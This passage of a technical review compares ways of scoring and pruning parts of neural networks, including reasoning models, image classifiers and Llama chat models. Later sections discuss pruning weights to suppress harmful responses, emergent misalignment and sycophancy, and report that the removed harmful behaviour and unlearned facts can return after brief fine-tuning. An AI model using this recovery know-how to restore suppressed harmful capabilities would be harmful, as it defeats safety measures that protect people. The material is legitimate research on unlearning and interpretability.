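Mishra kept the model, the examples and the formula the same, and changed only which tokens count towards the loss. The study is a single-author preprint that tests four small models on one benchmark, GSM8K. Two of the models were trained to reason by imitating a larger one (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters), and two are ordinary chat models of the same sizes (Qwen2.5-Instruct). Mishra scored each head by ablating it on 128 correctly solved problems.

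The tokens were the model's written reasoning, the final answer after that reasoning, or the final answer with the reasoning deleted from the prompt. The resulting rankings of heads had little in common. Across the four models, the rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.12 to 0.35 between answer-token and reasoning-token scores, and −0.01 to 0.12 between answer scores with and without the reasoning in the prompt.

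Each model's lowest-scoring heads were then pruned, up to roughly the number at which pruning by reasoning-token scores halved its accuracy. The table shows how many more points of accuracy each model kept when heads were scored on reasoning tokens rather than answer tokens.

| Model | Heads removed | Points saved | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
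| Chat, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| Distilled, 7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Chat, 7B | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

Scoring the reasoning was better in all five runs for both 1.5-billion-parameter models. The results for the 7-billion-parameter models are inconclusive. The three runs of the distilled one gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, so scoring the reasoning could have a large benefit, a large harm or neither.

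Mishra traces the damage to the near-zero loss on answer tokens. In the distilled models, this loss leaves little importance to measure, and one head accounts for at least 97% of it. The same head ranks first when the loss covers the reasoning tokens, but the two objectives rank most of the other heads differently, and pruning depends on those rankings.

The near-zero loss cannot be the whole explanation. Deleting the reasoning from the prompt raises the loss on the answer by 1.2 to 1.7, which is large enough to use for scoring. Pruning by those scores still did as badly, ending 27.6 and 35.9 points behind reasoning-token scoring in the two smaller models. A more likely reason is that scoring only the answer favors heads that help the model guess a number directly, whereas the pruned model has to work it out over many steps.

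Mishra also predicted, before running the experiment, that answer-token scoring would do the most harm in models where a single head dominates. Across the four models, the correlation was −0.80, the opposite of the prediction. The result is inconclusive because it rests on only four data points, two of them very noisy.

The choice of evaluation measure can also change which scoring objective looks better. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, answer-token scoring left the loss on reasoning tokens 3.18 higher, which multiplies perplexity by about 24, and accuracy was also worse. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, answer-token scoring left the loss 0.35 lower but accuracy 20.5 points lower. Mishra recommends judging pruned reasoning models by accuracy. This is sensible, but loss and accuracy conflicted only in the larger models, where the accuracy figures are uncertain.

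### Are scores for single units reproducible?

Mishra also tested how small a unit can be before its score becomes noise, using the MLP neurons of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Mishra ablated the neurons in groups, scored the groups on each half of the calibration data, and correlated the two rankings.

| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
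| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Rankings of single neurons were barely reproducible. Ablating one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 that numerical rounding can cause. Scores became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons.

The effects of removing single neurons also did not sum to the effect of removing them together. In each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum of the separate effects was negative, which implies that removing the whole group would lower the loss, but doing so raised the loss in 45 of the groups. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. Rounding error could also explain it, because each separate effect is smaller than the rounding level and a slight bias in the rounding would accumulate over 100 neurons. Such a bias is more plausible because all 50 sums had the same sign.

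These results can be reconciled with the sycophancy study, where reruns recovered 70% to 85% of 1,000 single weights, because a ranking can be mostly noise and still have a stable top. Mishra correlated rankings of all the sampled units, most of which hardly matter, while Shapira and colleagues looked only at the extreme top of the ranking. Shapira and colleagues also used gradients, which give the slope of the loss directly, without having to detect a tiny difference between two losses. Mishra tried a gradient-based estimate for neurons too, but its rank correlation with true ablation was 0.65, too low to pass the study's own check.

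#### Subtracting a baseline

Mishra's last comparison uses a difference score meant to pick out heads that serve reasoning in particular. The score is a head's importance for reasoning minus its importance for matched text without reasoning. Its ranking of heads differed from the ranking by plain importance no more than its own rankings differed between two halves of the data, so the apparent disagreement was within the noise. With a better-matched baseline, the same reasoning in shuffled order, the difference score's ranking was closer to the plain importance ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

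The result was clearer for neurons. Ablating the 1% with the highest difference scores raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.42, while ablating the 1% with the highest plain importance raised it by 0.70. At 10%, the increases were 1.47 and 1.68. Ablating random groups of neurons raised the loss by at most 0.085. Mishra concludes that an engineer who wants to preserve reasoning should protect the neurons with the highest plain importance.

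That result is expected, since plain importance estimates damage to reasoning. The experiment did not measure damage to other abilities. The difference score could still be better for removing reasoning if removing its highest-scoring neurons does less damage to other abilities relative to the damage to reasoning.

### Relevance, gradients and magnitude

An older comparison changes the formula and keeps the data. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, proposed scoring the parts of an image classifier by layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique for explaining predictions that Danek and Ramaswamy later used. The calculation starts with a relevance of 1 at the output for the correct class and passes it backwards. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units i that feed it, according to their positive contributions:

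R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_i′ (a_i′ w_i′j)⁺ × R_j,

where a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight from i to j, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A filter's score is the sum of the relevance of its units, and the filters with the lowest scores go first.

Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 1, 3 and −2 from three other units. The positive contributions add up to 4, so the three units get relevances of 0.25, 0.75 and 0. These are shares of the credit for the output, not estimates of how the loss would change. Calculating them takes about as long as computing a gradient.

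Yeom and colleagues compared relevance with magnitude, gradient size, and a first-order Taylor estimate of the change in loss on small networks that classified points in a plane. Each network had 3,000 hidden neurons, and the scores came from 10 points per class. The table shows the percentage of the 250 highest-ranked and 250 lowest-ranked neurons that each criterion shared with relevance, averaged over 50 repetitions. Two random sets of 250 neurons would share 8.3% on average.

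| Task | Magnitude, highest | Taylor, highest | Gradient, highest | Magnitude, lowest | Taylor, lowest | Gradient, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons, 2 classes | 8.3 | 36.1 | 36.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Circles, 2 classes | 8.6 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 4 classes | 23.2 | 31.2 | 29.9 | 9.8 | 22.0 | 21.5 |

On the two-class tasks, the top neurons by relevance and by magnitude overlapped no more than chance predicts. Yet when a third of the neurons were removed, pruning by these two criteria preserved the network's decisions best. Taylor and gradient scores shared far more of their top neurons with relevance, but pruning by them did much more damage. As with magnitude pruning and Wanda, a larger overlap did not mean a more similar result.

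Among the lowest-ranked neurons, the overlap between two criteria can depend heavily on how many neurons are selected. On the moons task, relevance and Taylor scores shared 0.6% of their lowest 250 neurons, well below chance, but 63.9% of their lowest 1,000, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Ties may explain the difference. A neuron that is silent on all the sample points scores exactly zero on both criteria, so if many neurons are silent, the order among them is arbitrary. The two criteria could then have similar neurons in their lowest 1,000 but different ones in their lowest 250.

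When the scores were recomputed with new sample points, 93% to 94% of the top 250 neurons stayed the same for relevance, 64% to 76% for gradient scores, and only 46% to 51% for Taylor scores. The 36% overlap between Taylor and relevance on the moons task is therefore not far below the 51% overlap between Taylor reruns. Even for relevance, the rank correlation between reruns over all 3,000 neurons was only about 0.15, so here too the top neurons were stable while the order of the rest was nearly random.

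In full-sized image classifiers, pruning by relevance or magnitude removed more filters from the later layers, while pruning by Taylor or gradient scores removed more from the earlier ones. The criterion's effect on accuracy depended on retraining. With 55% of its filters removed and fine-tuning after each round of pruning, ResNet-50 classified 85.4% of scenes correctly when pruned by relevance and between 78.7% and 80.3% when pruned by the other criteria. Without fine-tuning, and with only three classes to distinguish, pruning by relevance gave higher accuracy than pruning by Taylor scores, by up to 61.8 points in ResNet-18 and up to 51.8 in ResNet-50.

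#### The 2024 revision

In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) searched for the variants of relevance propagation that work best for pruning. They divided each network into four groups of layers and tried different relevance rules in each. They also extended the method to a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention and MLP layers. The search maximised accuracy averaged over 20 levels of pruning, so the real objective was accuracy after pruning, with the relevance rules as settings to tune.

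A simple rule that divides relevance in proportion to all the contributions, including negative ones, did well in most networks. In the example above, the contributions of 1, 3 and −2 add up to 2, so the relevances become 0.5, 1.5 and −1. Hatefi and colleagues also found that removing the components with relevance nearest to zero first works best. The revised rule therefore removes the unit that contributes 1, whereas the original removes the unit that contributes −2, because it gives that unit a relevance of 0. Removing the unit that contributes 1 disturbs the next layer less, because it changes the sum by 1 instead of 2.

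The table gives the largest percentage of components that could be removed without retraining while keeping 95% of the original accuracy on three classes. The uncertainty is about 3 points.

| Components | Original rule | Tuned rules | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 filters | 21 | 26 | 6 |
| ResNet-18 filters | 18 | 41 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 filters | 27 | 45 | 5 |
| Vision transformer, MLP neurons | 48 | 57 | 26 |
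| Vision transformer, attention heads | 44 | 66 | 47 |

For attention heads, the original rule was slightly worse than removing heads at random, while the tuned rules allowed 50% more heads to be removed. Two relevance scores can therefore differ more from each other in their results than one of them differs from random choice. Rules that give faithful heatmaps of an image also did not always give good pruning scores. In the transformer, a set of rules designed for explanation allowed only 51% of the heads to be removed.

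### Matching the objective to the retraining

Engineers often retrain a pruned model, and the best weights to keep might depend on the loss used for retraining. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, tested this on Llama chat models. They scored each attention head and MLP channel by adding up the absolute first-order scores of its weights, then removed those with the lowest totals. They retrained the model either on the ordinary next-token loss or by distillation, which trains a model to match a larger model's token probabilities. They also computed the pruning scores from either loss, so pruning and retraining could use the same loss or different ones.

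| Accuracy | Same loss in both stages | Different losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.98 |
| General knowledge and science | 37.9% | 38.5% | 0.13 |
| Average | 38.7% | 39.3% | 0.12 |

Matching the losses brought no detectable benefit, and the small differences favored mismatched losses. The GSM8K result is weak evidence because the models could hardly do the task after pruning. Salim and colleagues also ran each training only once, on 2.5 million tokens, and note that one loss may train a model better than the other, regardless of whether the losses match.

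They compared accuracy after retraining but not the lists of removed components. The two losses may have selected nearly the same heads and channels, or they may have selected different ones and retraining made up for the difference, as refitting largely did for Wagner and colleagues. Only a comparison of the selections, with reruns for reference, could show which happened.

The choice of data mattered more than whether the losses matched. Problems from the target task, alone or mixed with general text, worked best for choosing what to prune, while instruction-following examples worked best for retraining. Pruning damaged instruction-following first, so a model could lose marks on a maths problem because it no longer gave its answer in the expected form.

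Salim and colleagues suggest that scores become outdated once the rest of the model changes. After pruning, they rescored the surviving components with the same data and formula and compared the new ranking with the old one within each layer. The rank correlation was between 0.95 and 0.98 after pruning 10% of the components, and between 0.69 and 0.77 after pruning 50%. The most and least important fifths of the survivors mostly kept their places, and the components in the middle moved most. Pruning half of a model in one step relies on the old ranking in that middle range, which may be why pruning in several rounds, with new scores each time, preserves accuracy better.

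## Does a high score show that a weight carries the concept?

After Orgad and colleagues zeroed about 0.001% of a model's weights, the model mostly stopped producing harmful responses. The conclusion that those weights held the ability to produce them combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score predicts the effect of removal | Real removals whose effects match the predictions |
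| The weights are necessary for the behaviour | The behaviour weakens without them, and weakens less after comparable removals |
| The weights are sufficient for the behaviour | The behaviour survives the removal of everything else |
| The weights store the concept | Independent knowledge of where training put the information, or a failure to recover it once the weights are gone |

Scores tracked true effects closely for the filters that Molchanov and colleagues tested, but much less closely for the neurons that Mishra tested.

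Sufficiency is harder to show than necessity. When Orgad and colleagues kept only their selected weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed, as any language model would with so little left. Haider and colleagues use a milder test for their circuits, giving the removed parts values from an altered prompt instead of setting them to zero.

A weight's score is weakest as evidence that the weight stores the concept. Suppose a network has three weights, a₁ = 7, a₂ = 3 and b = 1, and outputs a₁ × b on one question and a₂ × b on another. Each weight's score is the average drop in output across the two questions when that weight is removed.

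| Weight removed | Drop on question 1 | Drop on question 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 7 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| a₂ = 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| b = 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The weight b has the highest score, but it only passes the answers on. The two numbers that distinguish the answers are in a₁ and a₂. All three scores are exact, so a better estimate would not change the ranking.

A weight can score highly without storing the behaviour that pruning it is meant to prevent. When Orgad and colleagues pruned high-scoring weights to prevent emergent misalignment, the model had not yet learned the misaligned behaviour, so those weights could not have stored it.

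### Redundant weights

Low scores can also mislead when weights duplicate each other, whether the scores come from removing one weight at a time, from gradients or from curvature. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), where the weights a and b both equal 1. Removing either weight leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Small changes to either weight keep the sum above 1, so the gradients and second derivatives are all zero.

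In this network, either weight is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, but at least one of them must remain. Rescoring after each deletion reveals this, because removing b lowers the output by 1 once a is gone.

Another remedy is the Shapley value, which is the average effect of removing a weight over every order of removing the weights. Removing a has no effect if it goes first and an effect of 1 if it goes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5, and so is b's. Integrated gradients give the same result. If both weights grow together from 0 to 1, the output rises only during the first half of the path, so each weight's gradient is 1 for that half and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.5.

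These values divide credit for the full effect of 1, but they don't predict what a single deletion will do. Removing either weight from the intact network does not have an effect of 0.5. Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for large networks, since 1,000 weights give about 10³⁰⁰ combinations to check for each weight.

Adding up individual scores can also overstate their combined effect. In the network with two questions, removing a₁ lowers the first answer by 7, and so does removing b. Their scores on that question add up to 14, but removing both lowers the answer by only 7. The sum can even have the wrong sign, as with Mishra's groups of neurons.

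### Pathways that the intact network does not use

A set of neurons can reproduce a network's output without having contributed to it. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, demonstrated this in image classifiers. They wanted to find the neurons responsible for a classifier's response to one particular image. Earlier researchers had searched for them with a pruning objective:

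minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m∘a)), keeping at most κ neurons.

Here Φ(x) is the network's output on image x, a is the list of its neurons' activations, m is a mask of 0s and 1s, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. The objective is to find a small set of neurons that gives the same response, whether or not those neurons were originally active.

In these classifiers, a neuron outputs zero unless its inputs add up to more than zero. A neuron that outputs zero on an image contributes nothing to the response, and Khakzar and colleagues prove that its Shapley value is zero. But pruning other neurons can make it active. For example, a neuron that receives 2 from one neuron and −3 from another has a total input of −1, so it outputs zero. Pruning the neuron that sends −3 raises the total to 2, which makes the receiving neuron active.

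Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy algorithm that exploits this:

1. Score every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest score above zero.
3. Repeat until only κ neurons are left.

Each step removes the active neuron with the smallest predicted effect on the response, so the response changes little. Silent neurons score exactly zero, so the algorithm skips them, and some become active as other neurons are removed. On 1,000 ImageNet images, when VGG-16 was pruned to 10% of its neurons, about 69% of the remaining neurons had been silent in the intact network.

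An algorithm designed to fail shows only that the objective allows such solutions. Khakzar and colleagues therefore also examined an existing method, Distillation Guided Routing, which learns a multiplier for each neuron and penalises large ones. When every multiplier started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had been inactive in the intact network. When the starting values were random, the selection differed much more from the set of neurons active in the intact network. The objective was the same both times, so the more sensible result came from the starting values.

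They recommend ranking neurons by their contribution in the intact network and keeping the highest. This automatically excludes silent neurons, so their absence is not evidence that the method works. Better evidence comes from images they generated to maximise each pathway's response. For a photograph of figs, the images for the pathways with the highest contributions showed recognisable figs, while those for the greedy pathway and the one learned from random starting values looked something like noise.

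One of the recommended scores is the same activation-times-gradient product that the greedy algorithm uses, but the greedy algorithm skips zeros and recomputes its scores after every removal. Although rescoring solves the problem of redundant weights, each new score describes a network further from the original. This is fine for compression, where the pruned network is the product, but it can lead the search away from the original network when the goal is to explain it.

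### Removed concepts can come back

If a model stored a concept only in one set of weights, deleting those weights should remove the concept until the model relearned it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied this relearning in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They used three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, which they had trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text.

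They ranked neurons by how much their average activation on place names differed from their average on other words. They then pruned the top-ranked half, retrained the model on the same labelling task, and ranked the neurons again. The table gives the F1 score across all types of name. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

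| Stage | DistilBERT, concept neurons | DistilGPT2, concept neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability to recognize place names, then regained most of it in two epochs of retraining. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did much more damage than pruning the highest-scoring ones. Lo and colleagues regard this as expected, but it is a problem for the score, because removing neurons that the task depends on should do more damage than removing random ones. The damage to DistilBERT also extended beyond place names, since its F1 score fell by about 95% for places and 96% for all names. The experiment is better evidence that models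 recover from heavy damage than that the pruned neurons held the concept.

The concept also moved between layers. DistilBERT's last layer had 22% of the neurons most responsive to place names before pruning and 9% after retraining, adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. Two layers earlier, the share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the responsive neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across layers. The DistilGPT2 results are hard to interpret because the last layer of the unpruned model has a share of 26% in one table and 7% in another.

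Neurons that took over the concept had tended to respond to similar words before retraining. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" afterward. Lo and colleagues caution that this relationship is loose.

#### Relearning or uncovering?

The retraining data in that study were full of labelled place names, so the models could have learned the concept again from scratch. If retraining could have supplied the information, recovery does not show that it survived.

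Suppose someone deletes b from the network with two questions, then retrains the network on the second question only, using small steps of gradient descent on the squared error. Training raises b to about 0.95 and a₂ to about 3.15, which restores the second answer, 3. The first answer also returns, as 6.7, even though no training example contained it, because a₁ still held the 7. Deleting a₁ instead would leave the first answer at 0 after the same retraining.

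Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on two-layer networks in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. Each network learned a logical formula made of several clauses, each true when all of its variables (four, for example) were true. A clause leaves a visible pattern in the first layer's weights, so the researchers could see whether the clause was still there.

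They used three methods to erase one clause at a time, until the network no longer recognised that clause but still recognised the others. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause. They then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs and counted the clause as recovered when the network detected 80% of its examples.

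| Erasure method | Epochs to recover, training on the erased clause | Epochs to recover, training on other clauses only | Share recovered, training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 83% |
| Distillation | 17 | – | 0% |

After gradient ascent or task vectors, retraining often brought the clause back even though the retraining data didn't contain it. These methods had barely changed the direction of the clause's weights. The cosine distance from the original pattern was below 0.02, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. After distillation, the distance was about 1.

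During retraining, the weights for a clause moved almost entirely along the same line as during erasure. Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding, rather than bringing the clause back by random drift. Random drift is unlikely, since a random direction in four dimensions would on average have only about 42% of its length along that line. But the variables in a clause all play the same role, so any training may move their weights together. That could explain part of the alignment, which was nearly as strong for unerased clauses.

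Large models show similar recoveries. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and reduced its accuracy on a set of facts to 0%. Retraining with harmful data raised accuracy above 60% in the worst case, and retraining with benign data restored some of the facts in most of the models. All five methods fine-tune the model instead of pruning it. Pruning destroys what the deleted weights held, but that may have been only something like b.

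Orgad and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned their pruned models on just 30 harmful examples. Much of the behaviour returned, across many kinds of request. Thirty examples are too few to teach all the knowledge those responses drew on, so most of it must have survived the pruning. The recovery was only partial. Some recovered responses looked like answers but lacked substance, and a language model rating usefulness gave low scores more often to the pruned models than to the unpruned ones.

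#### A standard for erasure

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the information. Relearning speed is a way to apply this standard below the level of behaviour. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures how quickly a model relearns what it was supposed to have forgotten. Among the logical networks, the distilled student is the closest to one that never learned the clause, and it needed 17 epochs to learn it. The networks treated with gradient ascent needed 7, which suggests they had a head start. For a large language model, training a comparison model without the information is usually too expensive.

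### What each control rules out

The controls in pruning experiments address different objections, and some are stricter than they look while others are weaker.

#### Random weights of the same size

As a control, Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights that matched the selected ones in number, magnitude and distribution across layers, so none of these properties explains the result.

However, the control is easy to beat. The paper points out that hardly any single weight in a model of this size matters, so removing almost any tiny random set would do nothing. But it also cites work by Yu and colleagues on a few "super weights", any one of which can cripple a whole model if removed. A selected set could therefore beat random weights just by including influential ones. Matching the random weights to the selected ones on magnitude times input size would make the control stricter, because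 weights on strong inputs affect the output more. Orgad and colleagues deliberately left the rows and neurons unmatched, since a weight's location within its matrix is part of what their score detects. General benchmarks and the comparison with the next-ranked weights do more to rule out that the selected weights are merely influential.

#### New wording

A weight can score high because it helps process the wording or format of the target examples. Testing on held-out phrasings rules this out, and Bayazit and colleagues did so with 20 rewordings of each fact. Testing in other languages is more demanding. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using English requests, then tested the pruned models on requests in English and nine other languages. Average harmfulness fell from 0.085 to 0.005 in Llama and from 0.064 to 0.011 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The starting values were low because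 the models already refused most of these requests, and some of the drop may come from extra refusals.

#### Closely related abilities

Weights can pass both of these tests and still support something broader than the target behaviour. Shapira and colleagues designed their sycophancy study around this possibility. Alone, their results on new questions and general benchmarks would have suggested that the weights were specific to sycophancy. Only the test of updating from reliable sources showed that the weights also supported something useful.

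A related ability can also seem to be missing when the model is only refusing to use it. Orgad and colleagues asked models to explain why requests were harmful. After pruning, Llama's refusal rate on this task rose from 50% to 100%, and that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 1% to 99%. The researchers then supplied the first ten tokens of an explanation and let the models continue. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama's explanations scored 4.2 (4.6 before pruning) and Qwen's scored 3.9 (5.0 before pruning), so most of the ability was still there. Refusals could also make the target behaviour seem to be missing, so the researchers also measured harmfulness after disabling refusals.

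#### Retraining

Retraining tests whether pruning erased information or only blocked its use. If a behaviour returns after retraining on a few examples, or on data that does not contain the behaviour, much of the information it depends on must have survived in the remaining weights.

A concept's failure to return after retraining is harder to interpret. In the study by Kodama and colleagues, the distilled networks did not recover the missing clause even when they trained on data for all the clauses. The researchers suggest that the student's new encoding had little room for another clause. A pruned model might likewise fail to relearn a concept because pruning made it worse at learning. An experimenter could rule this out by checking that the model learns comparable new material at a normal speed.

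Weights can pass all four controls without storing the concept. In the network with two questions, b would pass them if the network were retrained only on unrelated material that does not pass through b. This is why Boglioni and colleagues fixed the storage location before training. In their test, a classifier that looked for statistical traces of the restricted training in the weights did only slightly better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.485 compared with 0.438.

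### Can a score be useful without locating anything?

Someone who wants to change how a model behaves may not need to know where a concept is stored. If deleting the high-scoring weights reduces the target behaviour and leaves the model's other behaviour intact, the score is good enough for this purpose, even if those weights only pass information on.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of which weights to update matters little for removing or editing knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes controlled experiments in which updating randomly chosen regions of a model removed knowledge as effectively as updating regions picked by a localisation method. Boglioni and colleagues also cite studies by Hase and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues in which the success of an edit did not depend on targeting the parameters that such methods identified.

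The choice of weights matters more for pruning than for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can adjust whatever weights it is given until the output changes, whereas pruning can only delete them. This would explain why pruning random weights had no effect in the random control. Success with either method does not show where the information was stored.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats where knowledge is stored and which parameters to update as separate questions. Its method keeps the unlearning objective fixed and focuses on choosing which parameters to update and whether to change that choice later. Evidence about where knowledge is stored is one input to the decision, but the method does not aim to locate it.

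The strength of this reply depends on who can retrain the model. If nobody else can, suppressing the behaviour on every realistic input may be enough. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, which can recover information that pruning did not remove. Location then matters a great deal. In the tests by Boglioni and colleagues, erasure at the true location withstood later attacks.
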